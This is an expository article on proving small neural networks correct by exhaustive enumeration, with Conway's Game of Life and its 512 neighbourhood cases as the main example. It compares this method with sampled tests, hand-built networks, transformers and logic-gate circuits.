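# Exhaustive enumeration as a verification method for small neural networks on finite input spaces

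## The Game of Life rule and the question of whether a network has learned it

Exhaustive enumeration verifies a neural network by running it on every possible input and comparing each output with the correct one. This is practical only when there are few enough inputs to test, which excludes photographs and English sentences but leaves many smaller tasks. One such task is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes step by step under a rule with 512 cases. Researchers who train networks on it have to decide whether each network has learned the rule or has only made no mistakes so far.

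### Networks, training and verification

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a non-linear function, repeating this over several layers to produce an output. The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network gives the same output for the same input (with some complications from computer arithmetic).

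Training sets a network's weights, which start at random values. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks this way on a million random 32-by-32 boards, eight at a time, each paired with the board that follows it. The rule is not written into such a network, so anything its weights encode about Life comes from the examples.

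Training can fail even when good weights exist. Springer and Kenyon set 25 weights by hand so that a small network computed one step of Life perfectly. When they trained 64 copies of the same network from random starting weights, about 4.7% succeeded. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, trained a network of similar size successfully in all 128 runs by replacing ReLU with a quadratic function whose coefficients are also trained. A design's ability to express the rule is therefore little evidence that a particular trained copy has learned it, so each copy must be checked separately.

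The usual check is a sampled test, which runs the network on some inputs, often random ones, and counts the errors. Verification aims to establish a claim about every input in a stated set, called the input domain. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can prove that a small network is exact, rather than only test it on samples, when a language model has written its weights directly. One of their networks gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, and those dates are its domain. For an input outside the domain, the network still returns a weekday, with no warning. A claim of correctness therefore has to name its domain. It also needs a specification, which states exactly what the right output is for each input.

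### The rule and its 512 cases

Life is the invention of the mathematician John Conway. The first account in print, according to nLab's *Conway's game of life*, was Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* in October 1970. Every cell of a square grid is either alive (1) or dead (0), and all cells update at once. What a cell does next depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive:

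- with exactly two live neighbours, it keeps its present state;
- with exactly three, it is alive at the next step;
- with any other number, it is dead at the next step.

A finite board needs a convention for its edges. Springer and Kenyon treat everything beyond the edge as dead, while Ahmed and Davis join each edge to the opposite one, so the board wraps around. Under both conventions, every cell has a full neighbourhood of nine cells, including itself. Each cell has two possible states, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible neighbourhoods, and the rule assigns one output to each.

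The eight neighbours can form 256 patterns. The table sorts these by their number of live cells to show how many patterns lead to a live cell at the next step.

| Live neighbours | Patterns of the eight neighbours | Next state if the centre is alive | Next state if the centre is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9 | dead | dead |
| 2 | 28 | alive | dead |
| 3 | 56 | alive | alive |
| 4 to 8 | 163 | dead | dead |

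A live centre survives in 28 + 56 = 84 neighbourhoods, and a dead centre comes alive in 56. That makes 140 neighbourhoods with a live result and 372 with a dead one.

The rule is easy to misstate slightly. Ahmed and Davis list its conditions correctly, but then describe the function a network must learn as 1 when the neighbour count is two or three and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this would bring a dead cell with two live neighbours to life, giving 168 live results instead of 140. A network that had learned the correct rule would be marked wrong on 28 neighbourhoods if compared with this version.

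The Life rule depends only on the state of the centre cell and the number of live neighbours, so it distinguishes 18 situations (two centre states times nine possible counts). Checking one example of each is not enough to verify a trained network, because its output may differ between arrangements with the same count. For example, its weights could give some neighbours slightly more influence than others, and it could then be right on 55 of the 56 arrangements of three live neighbours and wrong on the other. Verification therefore requires checking all 512 possible inputs.

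The standard of success is also unusually strict. According to Springer in TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020), a network that fails even once has not learned the rules. Every Life configuration has exactly one correct next state, whereas some photographs have no clear right answer, and a network that sorts them can be very good at 95% accuracy.

### Convolution and attention

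Most networks for Life are convolutional. A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of the cells in a small window, using the same weights at every position on the grid. A three-by-three window fits Life closely because it covers the same neighbourhood that the rule uses.

Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, built a network of this kind by hand, and it is small enough to follow on paper. Write *c* for the centre cell and *n* for the number of live neighbours. The first layer produces five numbers from each window: *c* itself, and the count with four different offsets, ReLU(*n* − 1), ReLU(*n* − 2), ReLU(*n* − 3) and ReLU(*n* − 4). Call the last four r₁ to r₄. The second layer combines them into two numbers:

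*a* = ReLU(4/3 r₂ − 8/3 r₃ − 1/3 r₄ − 1/3)

*b* = ReLU(3/2 *c* + 5/4 r₁ − 5 r₂ − 1/4 r₃ − 1/4 r₄ − 7/4)

The output is *a* + *b*. With three live neighbours, r₁ is 2, r₂ is 1 and the other two are 0, so *a* = 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. The −5 r₂ term makes the input to *b*'s ReLU negative, so *b* is 0 and the output is 1 whether the centre is live or dead. With two live neighbours, only r₁ is above zero. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is ReLU(3/2 *c* − 1/2), which is 1 for a live centre and 0 for a dead one. For all other counts, *a* and *b* are both 0. One can read the rule off these weights, but training usually produces weights that nobody can read this way, which makes it hard to tell whether a trained network has learned the rule.

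A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works differently. It dates from 2017, and Quanta Magazine (2022) describes it as a list of equations that serves as a kind of blueprint. Its characteristic part is attention. For Life, the transformer turns each cell into a list of numbers. For each cell, attention then computes how much weight to give every cell on the board, near or far, and takes the weighted average. A board of 16 by 16 cells therefore has 256 weights for each of its 256 cells. These weights form a square grid called the attention matrix, in which each row holds the weights for one cell. The transformer computes the weights anew for each board, so they can change with the board's contents.

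This design does not limit a cell to its eight neighbours, so to play Life, a transformer must learn during training to put weight on the right nine cells and disregard the other 247. In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a transformer on Life and reported near-perfect accuracy, which is still a failure by Springer's standard.

### The transformer of May 2025

In May 2025, a Hacker News user who goes by montebicyclelo published the blog post *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life just from examples*. It describes a transformer trained on random boards and their successors. The largest board size that worked was 16 by 16. The post claims that the network learned to use attention to compute a three-by-three convolution, and with it the Life rule, rather than acting as a statistical model that guesses the likeliest next board from boards it has seen.

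The author counted the network as converged once it got 1,024 training batches entirely right and then played 100 games of Life for 100 steps each without an error. In the Hacker News discussion, a reader named constantcrying objected that the post had shown that the network gave correct answers often enough to pass a test, but not that its weights amounted to the algorithm.

The author answered, "How could it not be computing the game of life algorithm?", citing the network's internals as well as its perfect record on boards outside its training data. The attention matrix has a pattern of diagonal stripes, as would be expected if each cell were averaging over its neighbourhood, and the author compared it with a hand-computed matrix that does this averaging. The author also used linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal numbers. After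 the attention step, the probes could recover each cell's previous state and its number of live neighbours. The network's final stage, a classifier, then turned this information into the next state.

constantcrying granted that the convolution pattern was evidence, but held that evidence and mathematical proof are different things. The attention matrix does not contain all the learned weights, and the classifier could still go wrong on some combination that it receives. The critic also found the author's own procedure telling. If the stripes proved that the network ran Life, why play 100 games to find out whether it had converged?

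The critic is right on the logic, but the author has more than a test score. A correct record together with a mechanism that would explain it is much stronger evidence than either alone. The appeal to new boards is the weaker part of the defence. When another reader asked whether the network was simply brute-forcing a small grid, the author replied that every board was random and unique, so the network could not have memorised them. But even a new board is made up of the same 512 possible neighbourhoods. A wrapped board of 16 by 16 cells contains 256 of them, counting repeats, so a network soon meets the common ones many times. Gilpin warns that equal scores on training and test boards do not measure generalisation in his own networks, because the rule has a limited number of input-output pairs and the networks had met all of them.

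Some readers objected on other grounds. The network stores a separate learned code for each position on the board, so there is no straightforward way to run it on a larger one. One commenter concluded that it could not have learned the rules, since someone who knows them can play on any board. This is a reasonable but different sense of "learned". A network could be right on every 16-by-16 board and useless on 17-by-17 boards, and whether this counts against it depends on which board sizes someone claims it can handle.

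The writer Gwern Branwen proposed settling the question by running the network on every possible three-by-three case and checking each answer. A picture of an attention matrix cannot rule out "a little floating point error somewhere" that makes the network get one rare case wrong, and 100 games might never include that case. He argued that if the network is fixed and deterministic and gets every case right, it cannot fail.

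In a later reply, preserved on the mirror site frontpage, the author reported a longer test of 10,000 boards for 100 steps each, which again found no errors and took 16 minutes. The author had also tried the full check on a variant of the network, with the attention weights fixed by hand so that each cell received information only from its own neighbourhood. That variant could be trained until it passed every three-by-three case.

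The author conceded that the same check would not be enough for the original network, with its learned attention, because a neighbourhood's position and the state of cells elsewhere on the board can both change the attention weights. The learned pattern only approximates a three-by-three convolution, and small inaccuracies in it could cause errors that no one has seen. The author still thought that the network was computing Life in an interpretable way, but checking it exhaustively would require running it on all 2²⁵⁶ possible 16-by-16 boards.

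## Checking all 512 neighbourhoods, step by step

Gwern Branwen's proposal needs only a short program. In the simplest case, the network takes one neighbourhood and returns one number, which is compared with a threshold to predict whether the centre cell is alive at the next step. A convolutional network with a three-by-three window does this at every position of the grid, so the program can give it the neighbourhoods one at a time.

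### The procedure

1. Count from 0 to 511. Call the current number *k*.
2. Write *k* as nine binary digits, with zeros in front where needed, and lay the digits out in three rows of three. A 1 is a live cell and a 0 is a dead one.
3. Encode the nine cells in the form that the network expects.
4. Run the network with its weights fixed and note the raw output.
5. Apply the threshold. If it is 0.5, any raw output above 0.5 counts as alive.
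6. Work out the correct answer from the rule and compare. If the two differ, record *k* as a failure.
7. Work out the margin, which is the distance between the raw output and the threshold, and keep the smallest margin so far.

When *k* = 100, the nine-digit binary form is 001100100, which gives the rows 001, 100 and 100. The centre is dead and three neighbours are alive, so the correct answer is alive. Each pattern of nine cells is the binary form of exactly one number from 0 to 511, so the loop reaches each neighbourhood exactly once.

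A programming notebook from September 2020, *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, contains working code for most of these steps. It generates the 512 squares, runs a network with hand-set weights on them, applies a threshold of 0.5 and compares the outputs with the rule. It found no mismatch, but its loop would have stopped at the first one. One mismatch is enough to refute a network, but a full check tests all 512 squares to find every mismatch.

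A mistake in step 3 or step 5 can invalidate the result. The notebook's network normally wraps each board around by copying cells from the opposite edge. For the check, the author switched this off so that a three-by-three input gives a single output for the centre cell. With wrapping on, the same input gives nine outputs, and the program has to pick out the middle one.

The threshold is part of what must be checked, because changing it can change the network's answers even when the weights stay the same. The notebook's author also trained a copy of the network from random weights, with a sigmoid as its last step, a function that maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The author measured success by a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when every live case has a higher raw output than every dead one. A score of 1 shows that some threshold works, but not which one. The author reported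 that 0.5 worked, but the code that then runs a glider (a small pattern that travels across the board) uses 0.1.

Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 give the same results here, because both fall between the outputs for dead and live cells. Calculated from the published weights, the raw output is at most about 0.013 where the cell should be dead and at least about 0.989 where it should be alive. The smallest margin is about 0.49 with the threshold at 0.5 but only about 0.09 with the threshold at 0.1, so the version with the lower threshold would tolerate much less disturbance from, for example, rounding.

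Step 6 needs a program for the rule, and that program can also have errors. The notebook contains two versions. One follows the usual wording, with separate conditions for live and dead centres. The other is more compact and makes a cell alive next if the whole neighbourhood, centre included, has at least three live cells and the eight neighbours have at most three. The two versions are not obviously equivalent, so the author ran both on all 512 squares and found that they agree. Counting the live results is another quick test, since the correct rule gives 140.

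### Why a clean pass is a proof

Let *f* be the network together with its threshold, and let *g* be the Life rule. The claim to prove is that *f*(*p*) = *g*(*p*) for every neighbourhood *p*. There are 512 neighbourhoods, numbered 0 to 511, so the claim consists of 512 equations and is true if all of them are true. The program checks each equation by calculating both sides. Mathematicians call this a proof by cases, or proof by exhaustion.

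The check covers all 512 neighbourhoods, so there is no need to generalise from tested cases to untested ones. Concluding that the network is correct because it played 100 games without an error does require that generalisation, however reasonable it may be. The result of the exhaustive check also holds regardless of how the network got its weights or whether anyone can interpret them.

The proof assumes that the loop covers the whole list, the comparison code is correct, and the network returns the same output each time it runs on the same input. The last assumption depends on how the computer rounds and orders its sums. A sceptic can test the other two by rewriting the program and repeating the run, which takes very little time. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their day-of-week network on every date in its domain, about 292,000 inputs, the run took eight seconds.

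A failed pass is also useful. One mismatch refutes the claim, and completing the loop finds every mismatch. It also gives the exact accuracy as a fraction of 512. This accuracy can look better than it is, since a network that always answers "dead" is right on 372 of the 512 neighbourhoods, or 72.7%. It also counts every neighbourhood once, although boards do not contain them equally often. If each cell is alive with probability one half, as in the boards Gilpin used for training, all 512 are equally likely, and the accuracy is also the share of cells the network should get right on average. On boards with a different mix of neighbourhoods, that share can differ.

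### A network that can be checked on paper

The rule can be built into a network with a single hidden layer. Let *N* be the number of live neighbours and *c* the state of the centre, 1 or 0. Define

*x* = 2*N* + *c*

A three-by-three window computes this if its weight is 2 for each neighbour and 1 for the centre. Doubling *N* leaves room for *c*, so that each of the 18 combinations of count and centre has its own value of *x*, from 0 to 17. Three of the combinations lead to a live cell. A live centre with two live neighbours gives *x* = 5, a dead centre with three gives 6, and a live centre with three gives 7. The next state is therefore 1 exactly when *x* is 5, 6 or 7, and the network has to produce 1 on those three whole numbers and 0 on the others. Four ReLUs are enough:

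*y* = ReLU(*x* − 4) − ReLU(*x* − 5) − ReLU(*x* − 7) + ReLU(*x* − 8)

When *x* is at most 4, all four terms are zero, so *y* is 0. Between 4 and 5, only the first term is active, and *y* rises from 0 to 1. From 5, the second term falls as fast as the first rises, so *y* stays at 1. From 7, the third term also falls, and *y* reaches 0 at *x* = 8. After that, the fourth term rises as fast as the third falls, so *y* stays at 0, since *x* − 4 − (*x* − 5) − (*x* − 7) + (*x* − 8) = 0.

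Here are nine of the 512 rows. The second column gives the neighbourhood row by row, and the four ReLU columns give the terms before their signs are applied.

| *k* | Cells | *N* | *c* | *x* | ReLU(*x* − 4) | ReLU(*x* − 5) | ReLU(*x* − 7) | ReLU(*x* − 8) | *y* | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 / 000 / 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 16 | 000 / 010 / 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
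| 40 | 000 / 101 / 000 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 56 | 000 / 111 / 000 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | alive |
| 100 | 001 / 100 / 100 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | alive |
| 116 | 001 / 110 / 100 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | alive |
| 170 | 010 / 101 / 010 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 186 | 010 / 111 / 010 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | dead |
| 511 | 111 / 111 / 111 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0 | dead |

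The raw output is exactly 0 or 1 in every row, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.5. All the numbers involved are small integers, which computers add without rounding.

For this network, 18 rows would be enough, because its eight neighbour weights are equal and the output can depend only on *x*. This shortcut rarely works for a trained network. In the trained copy from *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, the eight neighbour weights of one filter range from 4.2058 to 4.2075. A proof that treated them as equal would need a further argument about how much the difference matters.

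A deliberate mistake shows what checking the full list adds. Suppose someone building the network types 3 instead of 2 for the weight of the top-left neighbour. Whenever that cell is alive, *x* is one too high. A dead centre with two live neighbours, including the top-left one, now has *x* = 5 and comes alive when it should stay dead. This happens in seven neighbourhoods. A live centre with three live neighbours, including the top-left one, now has *x* = 8 and dies when it should survive. This happens in another 21. The other 484 answers are still right, so the accuracy is 94.5%.

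The top-left cell is alive in all 28 failures, so anyone reading the list would know which weight to look at. A check with one example of each of the 18 situations could easily have missed the fault. The faulty network passes all 18 if the top-left cell is dead in every example except those with eight live neighbours, where it has to be alive.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this check on two networks for Life, one that computes a single generation and one that computes four in a row. Each block in these networks computes one generation, and every block matched the rule on all 512 neighbourhoods.

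### Google's circuit of logic gates

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google (2025) used the 512 cases as their training set. Their network for Life is built from logic gates instead of weighted sums. Each gate takes two bits and returns one. The two input bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different gates. They include AND, OR, XOR and two pass-through gates, which return one of their inputs unchanged. The wiring stays fixed, and training determines which of the 16 functions each gate computes.

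Training by small adjustments does not work directly on such a circuit, because a gate cannot become slightly more like AND. Miotti and colleagues therefore trained a relaxed version in which signals can take any value between 0 and 1, AND becomes the product *ab*, and OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. Both formulas match the ordinary gates when *a* and *b* are 0 or 1. Each relaxed gate computes all 16 functions and returns their weighted average, and training adjusts the weights. Afterwards each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

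According to Miotti and colleagues, the model learned the rules perfectly. They ran the final circuit on a larger grid, and gliders, blocks and other well-known Life patterns behaved as they should. Of the circuit's 3,199 gates, 336 were active, meaning they did more than pass an input through. The circuit may not need all 336. In another experiment in the paper, a circuit that draws a checkerboard had 22 active gates, and only five were left after the team removed those with no connection to the output.

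According to the paper, a model that gets all 512 training cases right has learned the complete rule. This is the same proof by cases as before, and it holds only for the version of the network that produced the answers. Training reduces the error of the relaxed network, but people afterwards run the discrete circuit, so a perfect score for the relaxed network does not prove that the discrete circuit is correct.

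A relaxed network and its final circuit can disagree even on a single gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes a relaxed gate with weight 0.4 on "return *A*", 0.3 on "return *B*" and 0.3 on "*A* OR *B*". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it gives 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which matches OR in all four cases with a threshold of 0.5. But the final circuit keeps only the function with the largest weight, "return *A*", which gives 0 on (0,1) where OR gives 1. The relaxed gate therefore passes an exhaustive check even though the final gate is wrong on one input in four.

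Rüttgers and colleagues avoid this by giving each gate four trainable numbers, one for each possible pair of input bits, and rounding each number to 0 or 1 at the end. The rounded gate is the closest one to the relaxed gate. In a deep circuit, though, relaxed gates also pass fractions to one another, and rounding changes the inputs to later gates.

The loss is measurable in larger networks. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) train circuits to recognise small photographs and report that converting a relaxed network to its discrete form can reduce accuracy by 3% on the same data. They cut this gap by 98% by adding random noise to the choice of gates during training. That may well be good enough for photographs, but a Life circuit has to get every case right, and even a small gap can mean that one is wrong.

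Having nearly all of each gate's weight on one function does not guarantee a good discrete circuit. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves this by constructing a sequence of ever larger networks. The relaxed version is the best possible and every gate comes arbitrarily close to having all its weight on one function, but the discrete circuit stays worse than the best available circuit by a fixed amount. In experiments on photographs, Gerlach also fixed single gates to their highest-weighted function and measured how the error changed. How widely a gate's weight had been spread beforehand was a poor predictor of that change.

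The theorem shows only that such networks exist, and nothing suggests that Google's Life circuit is one of them. With 512 inputs, we can check the discrete circuit directly, because running it on all of them takes no longer than running the relaxed one. If someone reduces the precision of an ordinary network's weights after training to save memory, the check must likewise use the final version of the network.

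### Training on every case

Google's training set contains all 512 cases. This breaks a rule that machine learning students learn early, which is to test a network only on examples kept out of training. Otherwise, a network that has memorised its training examples can look as good as one that has learned something general.

This check does not need a held-out set, which is used to estimate how a network will do on inputs it did not see in training. Here there are no such inputs. If the network has memorised all 512 answers, it is right on all 512 neighbourhoods, which is what is being claimed. A plain table of the 512 output bits would also rightly pass.

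Gilpin makes a stronger point about cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes Life. If any rule is allowed, each of the 512 neighbourhoods can lead to either state, independently of the others, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible rules. No network could then infer the result for one neighbourhood from the results for the other 511. A network that correctly fills in a missing entry of the Life table must be relying on some regularity, such as the fact that only the number of live neighbours matters. Whether networks learn such regularities is a good research question, and a held-out set is the right way to test it, but whether a finished network is correct is a separate question.

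A network still needs checking even if it was trained on every case. *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* reports training a 23-weight network on all 512 neighbourhoods. With Adam, a popular method for adjusting weights, some runs succeeded after a few hundred passes through the data, while others still got some cases wrong after thousands. Plain gradient descent, an older and simpler method, reliably succeeded in about 200 passes.

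### The specification and the domain

A clean pass shows that the network agrees with the specification, but the specification may be wrong. The day-of-week network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an error even though its specification was right. The language model that wrote the weights had to supply one constant, and it wrote 4 from memory when the correct value was 5. This put every answer off by one day, so the exhaustive check found no correct answers across 800 years of dates. After someone changed the constant, the network passed on every date.

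If the specification had contained the same wrong constant, the check would have found no failures, but the network would have been just as wrong. Comparing two programs for the rule, as the 2020 notebook does, catches mistakes that appear in only one of them. If one person wrote both and misunderstood the rule, the comparison doesn't help, and someone has to consult an outside authority.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to check the specification for a network that computes US income tax for 2024. Its figures came from memory, so the team compared all 14 thresholds and both standard deductions with the tax authority's announcement, and all of them matched. They also had to correct the description of the task, because the network follows the official rate schedule, while people with less than $100,000 of taxable income use a separate table. They warn that a wrong specification, such as an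 outdated tax schedule, "is certified just as readily".

The result also holds only within the input domain. Like the day-of-week network, some other networks give wrong answers without warning on inputs outside their domains. A Sudoku checker from the same project, certified for filled grids, reports an unfinished grid as invalid. A network that finds genes in DNA treats any letter other than A, C, G and T as outside a gene.

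Bhattacharjee and colleagues pair each certified network with an input guard, a small piece of ordinary code that runs first and rejects anything outside the domain. For dates, the guard checks that the date is real and falls between 1600 and 2399. For Sudoku, it counts the filled cells. These guards take little compute, but they are part of the system, and the proof is of little use without them.

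The hand-built Life network also needs a guard, which takes one line of code to test that each value is 0 or 1. The network's domain is every pattern of nine bits, so nothing can go wrong as long as the inputs pass that test. Image files, however, commonly store black as 0 and white as 255. If someone loads a board from such a file without converting it, any neighbourhood with a live cell has an *x* of at least 255, far above the range that produces a 1, and an empty neighbourhood still has *x* = 0. The network then outputs 0 for every cell, leaving the whole board dead after one step.

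### The function and the algorithm

Exhaustive enumeration checks only a network's inputs and outputs, so it proves which function the network computes but not how. The hand-built network above computes one weighted sum and tests whether it falls between 5 and 7. Gilpin's hand-built network combines four offset counts over two layers. Google's circuit passes bits through a few hundred gates, and a lookup table does no arithmetic. All of them compute the same function on the 512 neighbourhoods, so the check gives the same result for each.

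The difference between the networks affects the result only for inputs outside the domain. For a single live cell with the value 255 and eight dead neighbours, the hand-built network above outputs 0, so the cell dies, while Gilpin's network outputs 380.75, so the cell lives. Neither output is a mistake in the certified sense, because the certified claim doesn't cover cells with the value 255. The networks agree on every case in the domain, so one could have predicted this disagreement only by examining their inner workings.

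The 2025 dispute over the transformer conflated the function the model computes with the algorithm it uses. The variant with fixed attention gives the correct next state for all 512 neighbourhoods, which settles which function it computes. Enumeration can't show whether it does this by counting neighbours, so the probes and the attention pictures remain the relevant evidence on that question.

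## What sampled tests leave open

Suppose someone runs a network on 511 of the 512 neighbourhoods and finds every answer correct. Exactly two rules agree with those answers, the Life rule and the same rule with its untested entry reversed. The 511 results therefore don't logically determine the network's answer on the 512th neighbourhood.

Gilpin points out that no network can learn an arbitrary rule without seeing all its inputs. Similarly, a tester who assumes nothing about a network cannot infer its output for an untested input. Gilpin allows that a network trained mainly on rules of a certain type could form expectations about unseen inputs, and a tester can do the same. For example, someone who knows that the hand-built network weights all eight neighbours equally needs to check only 18 inputs. But the tester has to read the weights to know this, and cannot infer it from 511 correct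 outputs.

It is easy to make a network that is wrong on only one input. Gilpin's appendix describes a filter that detects one neighbourhood, with a weight of 1 on each cell that should be alive, a large negative weight on each cell that should be dead, and an offset of 1 minus the number of live cells in the pattern. After a ReLU, the filter gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for the other 511 patterns. Adding it to a correct network, or subtracting it, reverses the network's answer for that neighbourhood and leaves the others unchanged. How often training produces such isolated faults is an open question, but a test has to rule them out before anyone can call a network correct.

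### The cost of random draws

Suppose a test draws from the 512 neighbourhoods uniformly at random, with replacement. Each draw misses a particular neighbourhood with probability 511/512, so 512 draws all miss it with probability (511/512)⁵¹², which is about 0.37. A random test as long as the full check therefore leaves about 188 neighbourhoods untested on average.

Covering all of them takes far longer. When *j* neighbourhoods have yet to appear, a draw produces a new one with probability *j*/512, so the wait for the next new one is 512/*j* draws on average. Adding these waits from *j* = 512 down to *j* = 1 gives

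512 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/512) ≈ 3,490 draws,

nearly seven times the length of the full check.

A tester might accept less than full coverage and ask only how large the error rate could still be. Let *p* be the probability that the network is wrong on a random draw. Then *n* independent draws all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which a clean result becomes unlikely, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

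*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* clean draws, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. This means that if the rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean result would occur at most about 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* also depends on how common bad networks were to begin with, so it need not be 95%.

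A Life network with any error is wrong on at least one of the 512 neighbourhoods, so a network's error rate under these draws is either zero or at least 1/512. Ruling out error rates of 1/512 or more therefore rules out every error. The table shows how often a network with one wrong neighbourhood would pass the test.

| Test | Runs of the network | Chance that one wrong neighbourhood escapes |
|---|---|---|
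| Every neighbourhood once | 512 | none |
| Random draws | 512 | 37% |
| Random draws | 1,533 | 5% |
| Random draws | 2,356 | 1% |
| Random draws | 7,067 | one in a million |

In a domain of *D* equally likely inputs, ruling out a single wrong one with 95% confidence takes about 3*D* random draws, whatever the size of *D*. That is three times as many tests as exhaustive enumeration, which gives certainty. For Life, a tester who never draws the same neighbourhood twice still needs 487 draws for 95% confidence, and another 25 would cover all 512 neighbourhoods.

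### A fault that some boards hide

These figures assume that all 512 neighbourhoods are equally likely. On most boards, some are more common than others, and this can matter far more than the number of draws.

Suppose we add one more unit, ReLU(*N* + *c* − 8), to the output of the hand-built network, where *N* is the number of live neighbours and *c* is the state of the centre. *N* + *c* counts the live cells among all nine, so this unit, which is Gilpin's filter for the full neighbourhood, gives 1 when all nine are alive and 0 otherwise. A live cell with eight live neighbours should die, and the original network correctly outputs 0 for it. The new unit raises that output to 1, so the cell survives. The other 511 answers and their margins stay the same.

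If each cell is independently alive with probability *d*, a given neighbourhood is full with probability *d*⁹. The table applies this to wrapped 32-by-32 boards, each of which contains 1,024 neighbourhoods.

| Share of cells alive | Chance that a given neighbourhood is full | Boards per full neighbourhood, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 512 | half a board |
| 25% | 1 in 262,144 | 256 |
| 10% | 1 in a billion | about 980,000 |
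| 3% | about 2 in 10¹⁴ | about 50 billion |

Half-full boards expose the fault quickly. Even if we count only the 100 non-overlapping neighbourhoods that fit on each board, the chance that 100 boards contain no full neighbourhood is below one in 100 million. But at 3% density, a tester who ran a million boards would have only about a one in 50,000 chance of seeing the fault.

A density of 3% is realistic, because random boards thin out as a game of Life goes on and tend to settle near that level. However, cells on such boards are not independent, so the table's last row is only a rough guide to them. Live cells cluster because they need live neighbours to be born or to survive, and this can make crowded neighbourhoods much more common than *d*⁹. But a still life, which is a pattern that never changes, cannot contain a full neighbourhood, because the cell in the middle would die. A test made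 up only of still lifes would therefore never find this fault.

The faulty network's accuracy depends on the density of the test boards. It gets 99.8% of cells right on half-full boards and is practically perfect at 3% density. If each board's density *d* is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a tenth of all neighbourhoods are full (the average of *d*⁹ is 1/10), and accuracy falls to 90%.

An even worse network can score higher on a sampled test. Ahmed and Davis trained networks on boards with 95% of cells alive, and every type they tried at that density failed to learn Life. Nearly all cells on such a board die of overcrowding, and most training batches of eight boards had no live cell left after one step. Under the Life rule, a network that always predicts "dead" would be right on about 99.998% of cells on these boards but wrong on 140 of the 512 neighbourhoods.

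### How researchers have tested Life networks

Gilpin's tests come close to a full check. He trained each network on 500 random boards of 10 by 10 cells, half full on average, so each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods appeared about 98 times. Training stopped when the network got every cell right on a second set of 100 boards, and Gilpin then tested it on five batches of new boards. The paper gives two batch sizes, so this could mean 50 boards or 2,500. Even 50 boards contain 5,000 neighbourhoods. If these were independent draws, the chance that at least one of the 512 never appeared would be about 3%.

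Gilpin also ran his trained networks on all 512 neighbourhoods to study which neurons became active. Comparing the networks' outputs on these inputs with the rule would have given a proof instead of a very good test.

Springer and Kenyon define success as perfect accuracy on all boards, but their evidence comes from random boards. They treat a loss below 0.01 as a sign that a network has reached a stable 100% accuracy. The loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gives to a cell's correct next state. A wrong prediction with *q* just below one half has a loss of about 0.69, so an average of 0.01 is possible even with such errors on up to 1.4% of cells.

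Their way of drawing boards is better suited to finding faults than their threshold is. For each board, they draw a density between 0 and 1 and then fill the cells at that density. Away from the edges, a particular neighbourhood with *j* live cells has probability 1/(10 × C(9, *j*)), where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cells out of nine. This is 1/10 for the full and the empty neighbourhood, and 1/1,260 for the rarest ones, which have four or five live cells. Every pattern therefore appears often enough that counting wrong cells would soon reveal an error on it. But if the network's output for one of the rarest patterns were only slightly on the wrong side, the error would add only about 0.0005 to the loss.

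Ahmed and Davis count wrong cells. They check each network on 304 boards of 32 by 32 cells and stop training once it scores perfectly after two updates in a row. Each check makes 311,296 predictions, 608 times the 512 needed to test every possible three-by-three neighbourhood once. The boards are a mixture of states that evolved from random starts and hand-picked gliders, still lifes and oscillators (patterns that repeat). Such boards contain some neighbourhoods very often and others rarely. Because these networks use a three-by-three window, a perfect score is a complete check if all 512 neighbourhoods occur somewhere in the set, but it leaves any missing neighbourhood untested. A short program could count the distinct neighbourhoods to find out whether any are missing.

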